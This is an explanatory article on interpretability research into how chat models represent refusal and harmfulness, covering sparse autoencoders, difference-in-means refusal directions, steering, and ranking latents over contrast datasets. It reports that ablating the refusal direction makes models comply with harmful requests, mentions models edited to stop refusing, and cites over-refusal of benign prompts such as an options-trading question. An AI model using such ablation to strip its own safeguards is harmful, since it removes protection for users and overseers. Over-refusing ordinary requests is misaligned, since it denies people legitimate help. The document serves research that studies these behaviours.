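# Finding refusal and harmfulness in chat models with sparse autoencoder latents

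## Background: activations, directions and sparse autoencoder latents

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one as a sum of a few learned vectors. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how trained networks compute their outputs, use SAEs mostly to study language models, and refusal is one of the behaviours they look for. A chat model is a language model that its developers have trained further to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. For example, it tells a user how to bake a cake but refuses to explain how to build a bomb. The model's internal state comes to differ between these two cases before the first word of the reply, and researchers can look for that difference in the SAE's units, which are called latents.

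### The residual stream and the chat template

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. No layer replaces the vector. Each one computes something from it and adds the result back in. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe layer $l$ as two additions, which in slightly different letters are

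$$h'_l = h_{l-1} + \text{Attention}_l(h_{l-1}), \qquad h_l = h'_l + \text{MLP}_l(h'_l).$$

The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP step (a small network) works on each token separately. The running sum $h$ is the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, it holds 4,096 numbers per token and passes through 32 layers. The Bau Lab, on a course page, credits the idea to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a post from the AI company Anthropic. Since every layer adds to the same vector, later layers can use what earlier layers put there. *Talking Heads* traces this in two models, where layers write features into small subspaces of the stream and later layers read them. Below, an activation is the residual-stream vector of one token after one layer.

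The software around a chat model wraps the user's request in a chat template, fixed text that opens the user's turn, closes it after the request, and then opens the model's turn. Two positions matter for the study of refusal. The last instruction token is the final token of the user's request, and the last template token is the final token of the template, just before the reply begins.

Attention in these models only runs backwards, so an activation can depend only on its own token and earlier ones. The last instruction token is therefore the first position where an activation can depend on the whole request. At the last template token, the model computes the first token of its reply. Because the template text is the same for every prompt, any difference between two prompts' activations at that position has to come from the requests.

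Some of the fixed tokens have abnormally large activations. Yeo and colleagues leave out the token that marks the start of the text for this reason, and because it comes before the request and so cannot carry information about it. When training SAEs on a chat model, *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) leaves out the tokens that open the user's turn, which also have far larger activations than the other tokens.

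### Concepts as directions

A concept is a direction in the residual stream if the amount of that concept in an activation is how far the activation extends along some fixed vector. The dot product measures this distance by multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding the results.

For example, in a stream of three numbers instead of 4,096, a concept might have the direction $d = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, which has length 1. The dot product with $d$ is $1.8 + 3.2 + 0 = 5$ for the activation $a = (3, 4, 12)$ and $0.72 + 1.28 + 0 = 2$ for $b = (1.2, 1.6, 0)$, so $a$ contains more of the concept. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so it ignores their size. It is $5/13 \approx 0.38$ for $a$, which has length 13, and $2/2 = 1$ for $b$, which has length 2. Although $b$ contains less of the concept, its cosine similarity is higher because it points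 in exactly the same direction as $d$.

Researchers use the dot product to measure how strongly a concept is present, and the cosine to compare two directions, such as a latent's vector and a refusal direction (a direction whose strength controls whether the model refuses). Unlike in three dimensions, two random directions in thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) drew 32,768 random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and the closest pair had a cosine of only 0.09. With four times as many directions, the figure was 0.10. By comparison, among 36 latents related to wars, pandemics and similar disasters, even the least similar pair had a cosine of 0.28. A cosine of 0.3 between a latent and another direction is thus well beyond chance, though each vector still leaves most of the other unexplained. Real activations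 do not spread evenly over all directions, which makes the random baseline easier to exceed than a realistic one. He and colleagues also warn that cosine similarity does not directly measure similarity in meaning.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Individual neurons, the entries of a layer's internal vector, are poor units for interpreting a network because one neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so someone who sees that it is active learns little about the input.

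One explanation is superposition, a hypothesis that Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) put forward in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. A network that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons can give each concept its own direction, spread over many neurons, and let the directions overlap a little. The overlaps seldom cause confusion as long as few concepts are present at the same time.

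Bricken and colleagues tried to train models without superposition so that their neurons could be read directly, but concluded that this does not work for language models. Their toy example has a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features A, B, C and D, each of which determines the next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts correctly in a quarter of cases and assigns equal probability to three tokens in the rest, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always assigns equal probability to two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Training to reduce the loss therefore leads to a neuron that mixes two features, even without superposition. An SAE instead separates the features after the model is trained, without changing the model.

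### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let $x$ be one activation with $n$ entries. The SAE has $M$ latents, with $M$ much larger than $n$. Its encoder computes an activation for each latent,

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}),$$

and its decoder uses these as weights in a sum:

$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{M} z_j d_j + b_{\text{dec}} + \varepsilon.$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the biases $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are learned. The activation of latent $j$ on this token is $z_j$, which is never negative. Its decoder vector $d_j$ is the direction that the latent adds when it is active. The remainder $\varepsilon$ is the reconstruction error. In the narrower SAEs of Llama Scope, $n$ is 4,096 and $M$ is 32,768, and only about 50 latents are active on a typical token. Many papers call these units "features". Lieberum and colleagues call them "latents" and keep "feature" for the concepts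 that the model itself may be using, because the two may not match.

Recovering 32,768 numbers from 4,096 looks impossible, and in general it is. It becomes feasible only because nearly all of the 32,768 are zero. The training objective asks for this explicitly:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(z).$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction without the error term, $S(z)$ is a penalty that grows as more latents become active, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for sparsity. Neither term of the loss measures whether a person can make sense of the latents or how the latents affect the model's output. Because training ignores a latent's effect on the output, Bricken and colleagues use that effect later as an independent check.

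SAEs differ mainly in the function $f$. Suppose that the encoder's raw values for four latents are $(2.1,\ 0.3,\ -1.0,\ 0.8)$.

- A ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero, which gives $(2.1,\ 0.3,\ 0,\ 0.8)$, and relies on a penalty on the sum of the activations to push the small ones towards zero during training.
- A JumpReLU SAE zeroes everything below a threshold that training sets separately for each latent, so that with all thresholds at 0.5 the result is $(2.1,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0.8)$.
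- A TopK SAE keeps the $K$ largest values and zeroes the others, which for $K=1$ leaves $(2.1,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0)$ and makes the penalty unnecessary.

The choice affects counts of how often a latent fires. Under the TopK rule, a latent can be zero on a token just because other latents were stronger there. He et al. trained their SAEs with TopK and then replaced it with a fixed threshold, partly to avoid this.

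The error term $\varepsilon$ is never zero. When He and colleagues replaced the layer-15 activations of the base Llama model (the version before chat training) with reconstructions from one of their wider SAEs, the model's loss in predicting text rose by 0.162. If part of what distinguishes a harmful request lies in $\varepsilon$, ranking latents cannot find it, because no latent represents it.

Researchers also intervene on activations. In steering, they add a direction $d$ to the residual stream while the model runs, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha d$ with $\alpha$ as the strength, to see how the model's behaviour changes. In ablation, they remove a latent or a direction from the activations to see whether a behaviour depends on it. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 report from the interpretability company Goodfire, explains how to make such changes through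 an SAE without side effects from its imperfect reconstruction. Researchers change the value of $z_j$, decode, and add the original $\varepsilon$ back, so that whatever the SAE failed to capture stays the same.

### What a latent's label is

A trained latent has a number and a vector but no name. Another language model usually writes its label, a short summary of the texts on which the latent fires most. For Llama Scope, He and colleagues chose 768 latents at random and sent GPT-4o the 20 contexts with the highest activation for each. GPT-4o described the common pattern and scored its clarity from 1 to 5. The researchers also read a subset themselves and found about one in ten of those latents uninterpretable. Visitors to Neuronpedia's *Gemma-3-27B* page can search the labels for that model's latents.

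Labels of this kind describe the text that activates a latent most strongly. He et al. list this as a limitation, since a latent may respond to something else when it activates weakly. Goodfire instead sampled texts across the whole range of activation strengths and had Anthropic's model Claude write the labels. Goodfire then tested whether a model could use each label to distinguish a text that activates the latent from one that does not.

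That procedure still had trouble with many of the most influential latents. These often fire on special tokens and punctuation, and Claude tended to label them as being about the token itself rather than the information about the preceding text that the model had stored there. This matters for refusal because the last template token is a special token. A latent that tracks a coming refusal could be labeled as being about formatting, and a search for the word "refusal" would miss it. Yeo and colleagues rely on interventions rather than sorting latents by their explanations, because explanations can be unfaithful to what a latent does.

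### Public sparse autoencoders

Training a full set of SAEs takes a lot of computation. Lieberum and colleagues used more than a fifth as much as it took to train GPT-3, and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. Researchers studying refusal therefore tend to use existing SAEs. Yeo and colleagues, for instance, use Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, and apply SAEs trained on base models to the chat versions. The training data for both collections excludes start, end and padding tokens, as *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes, and so does the data for Gemma Scope's successor, Gemma Scope 2.

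That successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), has made SAEs for chat models much easier to obtain. The team started from the SAEs of each base model and trained them further on replies that the corresponding chat model had written to real users' prompts. Neuronpedia dates the release to December 2025. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the residual-stream SAEs at four selected depths for analysing directions found by other means. It also says that the team has deprioritised fundamental research on SAEs, so the release is a weaker endorsement of SAEs than its size suggests.

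Two more collections followed in 2026, both for Alibaba's Qwen models. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven models, only one of which is a chat model. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Qwen3 chat models but had not released the weights when their paper appeared. Access to an SAE can also be withdrawn, as when Goodfire retired the demo and programming interface through which outsiders used its SAE for the chat version of Llama-3-8B.

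| Collection | Described by | Residual-stream coverage | Trained on a chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, all layers; 27B, three layers | 9B only, three layers |
| Llama Scope | He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, all layers | none |
| Gemma Scope 2 | McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, five sizes from 270M to 27B, all layers | all five sizes |
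| Qwen-Scope | *Qwen-Scope* | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, all layers | Qwen3.5-27B only |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | He and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, all layers; 8B, layers 0 to 8 | all three |

In any of these collections, a researcher studying refusal faces tens of thousands of latents per layer, nearly all of them irrelevant. The Qwen Team describes two ways to find the relevant ones. The first is to search the labels for a promising description, which carries the risks already mentioned. The second is to compare how active each latent is on contrast datasets, two sets of prompts chosen to differ in one property such as harmfulness. The researcher then has to determine which latents respond to that property and which respond only to something else that happens to differ between the two sets.

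## Refusal and harmfulness directions in the residual stream

Researchers usually compare a candidate latent with a direction computed without an SAE. The standard method is the difference in means, which is the average activation on one set of prompts minus the average on another. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used this method to find a direction that largely controls refusal in each of 13 chat models. Later work separated that direction from one for harmfulness, and researchers still disagree about how many directions are needed to represent refusal and harmfulness.

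### A single direction for refusal

Let $x_i^{(l)}(p)$ be the activation for prompt $p$ at layer $l$ and token position $i$. The difference in means is

$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{p \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{p \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(p).$$

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, averaging $(5, 2)$ on harmful prompts and $(1, 1)$ on harmless ones. Then the difference between the averages is $r = (4, 1)$. The length of $r$ matters as well as its direction, because adding $r$ to the average harmless activation gives exactly the average harmful one.

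Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful requests from four public collections and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions. For each model, they computed the difference in means $r$ at every layer and every template token after the request. They then tested these candidate vectors on 32 further prompts of each kind and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing the model's other behaviour least. The models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters.

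The researchers tested the direction $r$ on 100 other Alpaca requests, which chat models normally answer. When they added $r$ to the activations of all tokens at the layer it came from, the models refused these requests. For example, Gemma 7B normally lists three benefits of yoga when asked, but with the direction added, it replied that it could not provide this information because yoga can be dangerous. When the researchers removed the direction from the models' activations, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests.

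The yoga reply doesn't show what the direction represents. The model may have come to represent yoga as harmful and refused for that reason, or the direction may only have made it begin a refusal, which it then continued with a typical reason. The data don't distinguish these explanations, because the models refuse nearly all of the harmful prompts and answer nearly all of the harmless ones. Harmfulness and refusal therefore vary together across the two sets, and the subtraction mixes them.

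It also picks up anything else that differs between the sets. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) used harmful prompts from AdvBench, one of the four collections, and harmless ones from Alpaca. In that data, every AdvBench prompt ended in a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt did. A classifier that used only the final punctuation reached an AUROC above 0.99. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before computing any directions.

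### Harmfulness at one token, refusal at another

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) set out to distinguish harmfulness from refusal in the chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. They suspected that refusal forms only after the model has processed the template tokens that follow the request, so they compared activations at the last instruction token with those at the last template token.

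Their test depends on prompts where the model refuses a harmless request or complies with a harmful one. They sorted prompts into four pools: harmful-refused, harmful-complied, benign-refused and benign-complied. Researchers also use such pools to select latents. The benign-refused prompts are cases of over-refusal. For example, Llama 3 refuses to explain how to "strangle options" to make money, although a strangle is an ordinary options trading strategy.

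At each layer and each of the two tokens, Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations of the harmful-refused pool and of the benign-complied pool. They then gave every other prompt a score that measures which average its activation $h$ resembles more:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmful-refused}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{benign-complied}}).$$

A positive score groups the prompt with the harmful-refused pool, and a negative score groups it with the benign-complied pool. The two mixed pools help distinguish whether activations cluster by harmfulness or by refusal. If they cluster by harmfulness, harmful-complied prompts should score above zero and benign-refused prompts below zero, with the signs reversed if they cluster by refusal.

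Across the layers of all three models, the average scores followed harmfulness at the last instruction token. At the last template token they followed refusal, from early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama 2. The researchers also tested the tokens just before and between these two positions, and only the last instruction token sorted both mixed pools by harmfulness in every model.

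The benign-refused prompts came from XSTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming keywords, and the benign-complied average included other XSTest questions that the model had answered. This overlap is a weakness in the data, because similar phrasing may partly explain why the two were close at the last instruction token. Phrasing less easily explains why the benign-refused prompts switch groups a few tokens later.

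Harmful prompts that the model complies with are also scarce. The usual collections supplied almost none, so Zhao and colleagues added prompts from Sorry-Bench, which covers a wider range of topics. The shortage can be worse in other models. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six of eight models refuse almost every harmful request in conversation, so for most of the eight, a refusal direction can't be derived from harmful prompts alone.

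Individual prompts also varied around these averages. In Zhao and colleagues' plot for Llama 2, the benign prompts that the model refused had clearly low harmfulness scores. Many of the harmful prompts it complied with had positive scores, but some did not, and in those cases the model may have failed to recognise the harm.

The researchers computed a difference in mean activations at each of the two positions. The harmfulness direction is the mean for harmful prompts minus the mean for harmless prompts at the last instruction token. The refusal direction is the mean for refused prompts minus the mean for accepted prompts at the last template token. In practice, both compare much the same prompts, mainly harmful ones that the model refuses and harmless ones that it answers, so the two directions differ in the token at which the activations were read. *HARC* (2026) extracts both directions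 from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B at the same two positions.

In Llama 2, the average cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions was about 0.1, while the activations of new prompts that the model refused had an average cosine similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction. Adding either direction nevertheless made models refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, at the best layer for each direction, adding the harmfulness direction produced refusals in 94% of cases and adding the refusal direction did so in 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in Llama 2 and Qwen2. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model may treat a harmfulness signal as a reason to refuse, but not always a sufficient one.

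### The reply-inversion task

Both directions can produce a refusal, so counting refusals cannot show whether the directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which a model should answer more affirmatively when it represents a request as more harmful.

1. They put a request into a sentence of the form "User wants to ..." and added a question, such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model has to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.
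2. Without steering, the model should answer "No" for a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, and "Certainly" for a harmful one.
3. They steered the model along one of the two directions and recorded whether the answer changed.

A direction that raises the model's estimate of harm should change its answer from "No" to "Certainly", while one that only makes the model more inclined to refuse should favour "No", a typical word of refusal. The results for Qwen2 were as follows.

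| Request | Answer without steering | Steering | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmless | No | harmfulness direction added | shifts to "Certainly" |
| harmless | No | refusal direction added | generally stays "No" |
| harmless | No | refusal direction subtracted | tends towards "Certainly" |
| harmful | Certainly | harmfulness direction subtracted | shifts to "No" |
| harmful | Certainly | refusal direction subtracted | stays "Certainly" |

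In the third row, subtracting the refusal direction from a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". If the direction stood for harmfulness, subtracting it should have made the request look even safer and left the answer at "No". The change is what one would expect from a direction that acts on the form of the reply. Other wordings of the question gave similar results, and so did Llama 3 with its own template. Zhao and colleagues had to adapt the wording to each model because small models sometimes ignored the question and responded to the original request.

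The two conditions in this comparison differ in where the steering is applied as well as in its direction, a flaw the paper reports in an appendix. Ideally, both directions would be added only to the tokens before the question, so that they could change only how the model interprets the request. The researchers did this with the harmfulness direction, but the refusal direction had almost no effect there, so they added it to all input tokens, including the question and the template.

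A second experiment partly makes up for this. Zhao and colleagues computed harmful-minus-harmless directions at several token positions and added each one at the same place, before the question. In Qwen2 and Llama 3, the direction from the last instruction token worked best at changing "No" to "Certainly", which supports the claim that this direction carries the model's assessment of harm.

The evidence for the claim about the refusal direction is weaker. If steering pushes the model towards the word "No", its answer could stay the same even if its assessment changed. The authors call the paper an existence proof that harmfulness is separable from refusal, and they tested only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

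### How many directions produce refusal

Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction is enough to make a model refuse, but there may be others. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for them in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. They started from a random vector, rather than an average of activations, and adjusted it by gradient descent until it had the effects expected of a refusal direction. The requirements included that adding more of the vector should make refusal steadily more likely, and that removing it from the activations should leave the model's behaviour on harmless prompts intact. When added to the activations on harmless requests, the resulting vectors produced refusals more effectively than the difference in means did.

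They then extended the search from single vectors to whole regions, which they call concept cones. For perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ of length 1, the cone is

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\} \setminus \{0\}.$$

The weights cannot be negative, because a negative weight might work against refusal. With $N = 2$, $b_1 = (1, 0)$ and $b_2 = (0, 1)$, the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane, and any vector in it, such as $(0.6, 0.8)$, should control refusal. Two researchers could find perpendicular refusal directions in the same model and both be right. Cosine similarity to a known refusal direction is therefore a poor test of whether a vector matters for refusal, since a vector with a low cosine may still lie in the cone.

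Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because later layers transform the activations and can turn a change along one direction into a change along the other. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore introduced a stricter criterion, representational independence, which requires that intervening on either direction leave the other unaffected across the layers. They report several refusal directions that meet it. However, gradient descent can find vectors that have the required effects but that the model doesn't use when it refuses ordinary prompts.

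Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, used a cheaper method, mainly on Qwen 3 models. It first trains a flexible classifier $f$ to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts by their last-token activations. It then averages the products of the classifier's gradients over all $n$ prompts,

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla f(x_j)\, \nabla f(x_j)^{\top},$$

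and takes the leading eigenvectors of $M$, which are the directions along which the classifier's output changes fastest. Winninger added the first five, one at a time, to the activations of Qwen 3 8B on harmless sentences. The first clearly caused refusals. The second caused some but soon made the output nonsensical, and the remaining three had little or no effect.

This evidence supports the single-direction account fairly well for inducing refusal, but Winninger's removal experiments suggest that the larger models have several directions. The paper offers no explanation for the conflict beyond a possible implementation error.

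Some of the extra directions may affect how a model refuses more than whether it does. Gemma-2-9B refuses both requests for dangerous instructions and requests to reveal its system prompt, but in different words. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, fitted one direction to each kind of request and found a cosine of 0.25 between them. They then added the difference in means between harmful and neutral prompts while the model answered questions about itself. It still refused more than 80% of the time, but words about harm and illegality rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. With random directions of the same size, the rate was between 1.13 and 2.16. When asked for the full text of its safety guidelines, the steered model said that it would not assist in illegal or harmful activities.

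When they did the opposite and added the self-reference direction to harmful requests, the effect was much smaller. Both experiments used only ten prompts, and each direction came from ten examples per category. The results agree with earlier work by Joad and colleagues on eleven categories of refusal. Khindkar and Povarova summarise that work as finding that the directions induce refusal about equally well and differ mainly in the style of refusal they produce.

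### Whether harmfulness has one direction

The harmfulness direction seems to vary more with the subject of the request than the refusal direction does. Zhao and colleagues computed separate directions for each risk category in CatQA, a collection of harmful questions. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those of the other categories, while the corresponding figure for the refusal directions was 0.89. So the single-direction account fits refusal better than the assessment of harm that comes before it.

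Some of this variation could be due to subject matter alone. A direction computed from prompts about malware will partly mean "software". Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, reduced the problem by pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one of nearly the same form. One pair asks for a plan to grow illegal cannabis in a hidden indoor operation, and the other half asks for the same plan with heirloom tomatoes. From 100 such pairs they computed a harm vector $v_c$ for each of 11 categories, and from a mixed set a general harm vector $v_g$. They then removed from each category vector whatever it shared with the general one:

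$$\tilde v_c = v_c - (v_c \cdot \hat v_g)\,\hat v_g, \qquad \hat v_g = v_g / \lVert v_g \rVert.$$

If $v_c = (3, 4)$ and $\hat v_g = (1, 0)$, the remainder is $(0, 4)$, which is perpendicular to the general harm direction. If the model represented harmfulness only along that direction, adding the remainder to a harmless request's activations should not make the model represent the request as harmful.

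In the reply-inversion task, adding the remainder sometimes changed the models' answers. Park and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B by adding the remainder only to the tokens of the harmless request. The remainders for hate and adult content produced the most new "Certainly" answers in all three models, while several others had almost no effect. The categories ranked in nearly the same order across models, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.97.

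When the team instead counted refusals of harmless requests, the order agreed less well across models (0.59 to 0.80), and a strong effect on judged harm did not guarantee a strong effect on refusal. In Qwen, the hate remainder raised the share of "Certainly" answers by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals in 1.0% of cases. The remainder for illegal activity raised "Certainly" answers by 5.1 points and caused refusals in 7.1% of cases. The refusal counts also included steering on the template tokens, so the interventions behind the two measures differed. Still, the results reproduce the separation between harmfulness and refusal that Zhao and colleagues found, and they do so with better matched prompts.

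Park and colleagues added the remainders at a layer where they were perpendicular to general harm. In later layers, most of the remainders still increased the activation's cosine with general harm, and by more than random perpendicular directions did. Effects like this led Wollschläger and colleagues to distrust perpendicularity as evidence of independence.

Llorente-Saguer studied 12 small models from four families, each as a base model, a chat model, and a chat model that others had edited to stop it refusing. A direction fitted to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts separated new harmful prompts from harmless ones with an average AUROC of 0.982, and the plain difference in means reached 0.975. The edited models scored within 0.003 of the unedited chat models. Recognition of harm therefore does not depend on the refusal direction. It does not come from chat training either, since base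 models do about as well.

These scores overstate how well the directions would work in use. When at most 1% of harmless prompts can be wrongly flagged, the fitted direction catches 79.7% of harmful prompts and the difference in means catches 70.6%.

Llorente-Saguer then summarized the four chat models' activations in two ways at the same layer. One used the activation at the last template token, as Arditi and colleagues did. The other used the largest value of each vector entry across the request's tokens. The resulting directions were on average 73° apart, although both came from harmful and harmless prompts and separated those prompts well. Removing the template-token direction hardly affected how well harm could be detected from the request's tokens.

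This makes the angles between directions harder to interpret. A low cosine between directions from different tokens, like the 0.1 that Zhao and colleagues measured, may mean that the model represents two concepts, or that it represents one concept differently at different positions. Llorente-Saguer states that the measurements do not distinguish between these explanations, so the evidence for two concepts comes mainly from steering. In Gemma 3, the chat model's harm direction is 73° from the base model's, and the base model's direction detects only 17.5% of harmful prompts in the chat model at the same false-alarm rate. A direction or SAE from a base model may therefore miss representations that the chat version uses.

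### From recognising harm to refusing

If harmfulness and refusal are separate, some part of the network has to turn a harmfulness signal into refusal. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, looked for that part in 18 pairs of base and chat models with 1 to 27 billion parameters by examining separately what each attention step and each MLP step adds to the residual stream.

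To measure recognition of harm, they trained a probe, a simple classifier, on each addition. To measure refusal, they calculated which next token the model would favour if it made its prediction directly from an activation $h$:

$$\text{RES}(h) = \log \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} e^{z_r(h)} - \log \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} e^{z_c(h)}.$$

Here $z_t(h)$ is the score of token $t$, $\mathcal{R}$ is a list of tokens typical of refusals, and $\mathcal{C}$ is a list of tokens typical of compliance. Suppose each list has one token, and the refusal token scores 4 and the compliance token scores 1. Then RES is 3. If an MLP step raises it to 4.5, that step contributes 1.5 towards refusal. The researchers compared these contributions between harmful and harmless prompts so that a general tendency to refuse would cancel out.

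Probes read harmfulness more easily from attention steps than from MLP steps in all 36 models, especially in early layers. But MLP steps contributed more towards refusal than attention steps did in all 18 chat models. Chat training increased the MLP contributions in every base-chat pair, without making harmfulness systematically easier to read. It also shifted these contributions to later layers. The last quarter of the layers accounted for a median of 23% of the positive MLP contributions in base models and 64% in chat models.

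This fits Llorente-Saguer's result that base models already distinguish harmful requests, and it suggests that chat training mostly teaches a model to act on the distinction. The refusal measure depends on the chosen lists of tokens, so it could miss a refusal that begins with unusual words. To check whether MLP steps had simply grown stronger in every direction, Weng and colleagues compared the refusal list with 16 matched lists of other tokens. The MLP steps favoured the refusal list by a factor of 4.2 in chat models, compared with 1.1 in base models.

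The timing also agrees with the two-token picture. In six Qwen models that reason at length before answering, harmfulness remained readable throughout the reasoning, but the MLP contributions towards refusal stayed weak until the position just before the visible answer. They jumped at that position whether or not the model had reasoned first. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, found that in the late layers, a direction for a compliant persona, nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, also influences whether a model expresses its refusal.

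## Ranking latents by activation sums over contrast datasets

The difference in means gives a single vector for refusal or harmfulness, but finding SAE latents that respond to harmful requests requires scoring every latent in the SAE. The simplest score compares a latent's total activation over a set of harmful prompts with its total over a set of harmless ones. This score is easy to compute, but a latent can score highly for reasons unrelated to harm.

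### The procedure

The researcher needs equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, a chat model, and an SAE for one of its layers.

1. Put every prompt into the chat template, run the model on it, and take the activation of every token at the SAE's layer.
2. Encode each activation with the SAE, which gives a value for every latent on every token.
3. For each latent, add up its values over all tokens of all harmful prompts, and do the same for the harmless prompts.
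4. Subtract the harmless total from the harmful total.
5. Rank the latents by this difference.
6. Read the texts on which the top latents fire, and note the exact tokens.

If $z_j(p,t)$ is the activation of latent $j$ on token $t$ of prompt $p$, and the prompt has $T_p$ tokens, then

$$S_j(D) = \sum_{p \in D} \sum_{t=1}^{T_p} z_j(p,t), \qquad \Delta_j = S_j(D_{\text{harmful}}) - S_j(D_{\text{harmless}}).$$

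$S_j(D)$ is the latent's activation sum over dataset $D$. Latents with a large positive $\Delta_j$ are the candidates. Those with a large negative $\Delta_j$ fire mainly on harmless prompts and are also worth reading, since they can reveal a flaw in the data. The researcher keeps only two running totals per latent, so large datasets need no extra storage.

The format of the prompts in step 1 matters. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, trained classifiers on latents to distinguish harmful from harmless biology prompts. The classifiers did better when the prompts had the same markers for human and assistant turns as the language model's training data. The researchers present this as preliminary work and recommend using the markers consistently for the model, the SAE and the classifier.

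Step 6 is a weak filter on its own. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a test in which OpenAI's o1 used short descriptions of latents to rank them by how well they should work on unfamiliar data. The ranking was roughly right, but the latent it ranked last, whose description seemed unrelated to the task, had the highest AUROC. Either the description was poor or the test data had some accidental property that the latent responded to.

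### Averages and firing rates

Most published studies normalise the sums. The mean per token divides each sum by the number of tokens in its dataset. The mean at one position uses a single token from each prompt, such as the last instruction token, so every prompt contributes one value regardless of its length. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* takes the difference between the average SAE encodings of harmless and harmful texts, and Yeo and colleagues use a difference in activation as one of the baselines for their method.

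Using one token position instead of summing over all tokens also changes which latents can rank highest. Suppose one latent has an activation of 4 on the last template token of all 100 harmful prompts, and a second has an activation of 4 on each of two weapon-related words in 60 of them. Neither fires on harmless prompts. The first latent's sum is 400 and the second's is 480, so the second ranks higher. At the last template token, the first has a mean of 4 and the second has a mean of 0. Sums over all tokens therefore favour latents that fire repeatedly within a request over latents that fire once, just before the reply.

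A firing rate counts how often a latent is active and disregards how strongly. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used firing rates to find latents that respond to whether a model knows anything about a named basketball player, film, city or song. They asked Gemma 2 models for facts about each one. If the model got at least two facts right, they counted the entity as known, and if it got every fact wrong, they counted it as unknown. They discarded the cases in between. They then read each latent at the final token of the name, $t^*$, and computed

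$$f_j(D) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{p \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[z_j(p,t^*) > 0\big], \qquad s_j = f_j(D_{\text{unknown}}) - f_j(D_{\text{known}}).$$

The bracket equals 1 if the latent fires and 0 otherwise. The separation score $s_j$ is 1 for a latent that fires on every unknown name and no known one, and 0 for a latent that fires equally often on both. To score latents that mark known entities, they reversed the subtraction.

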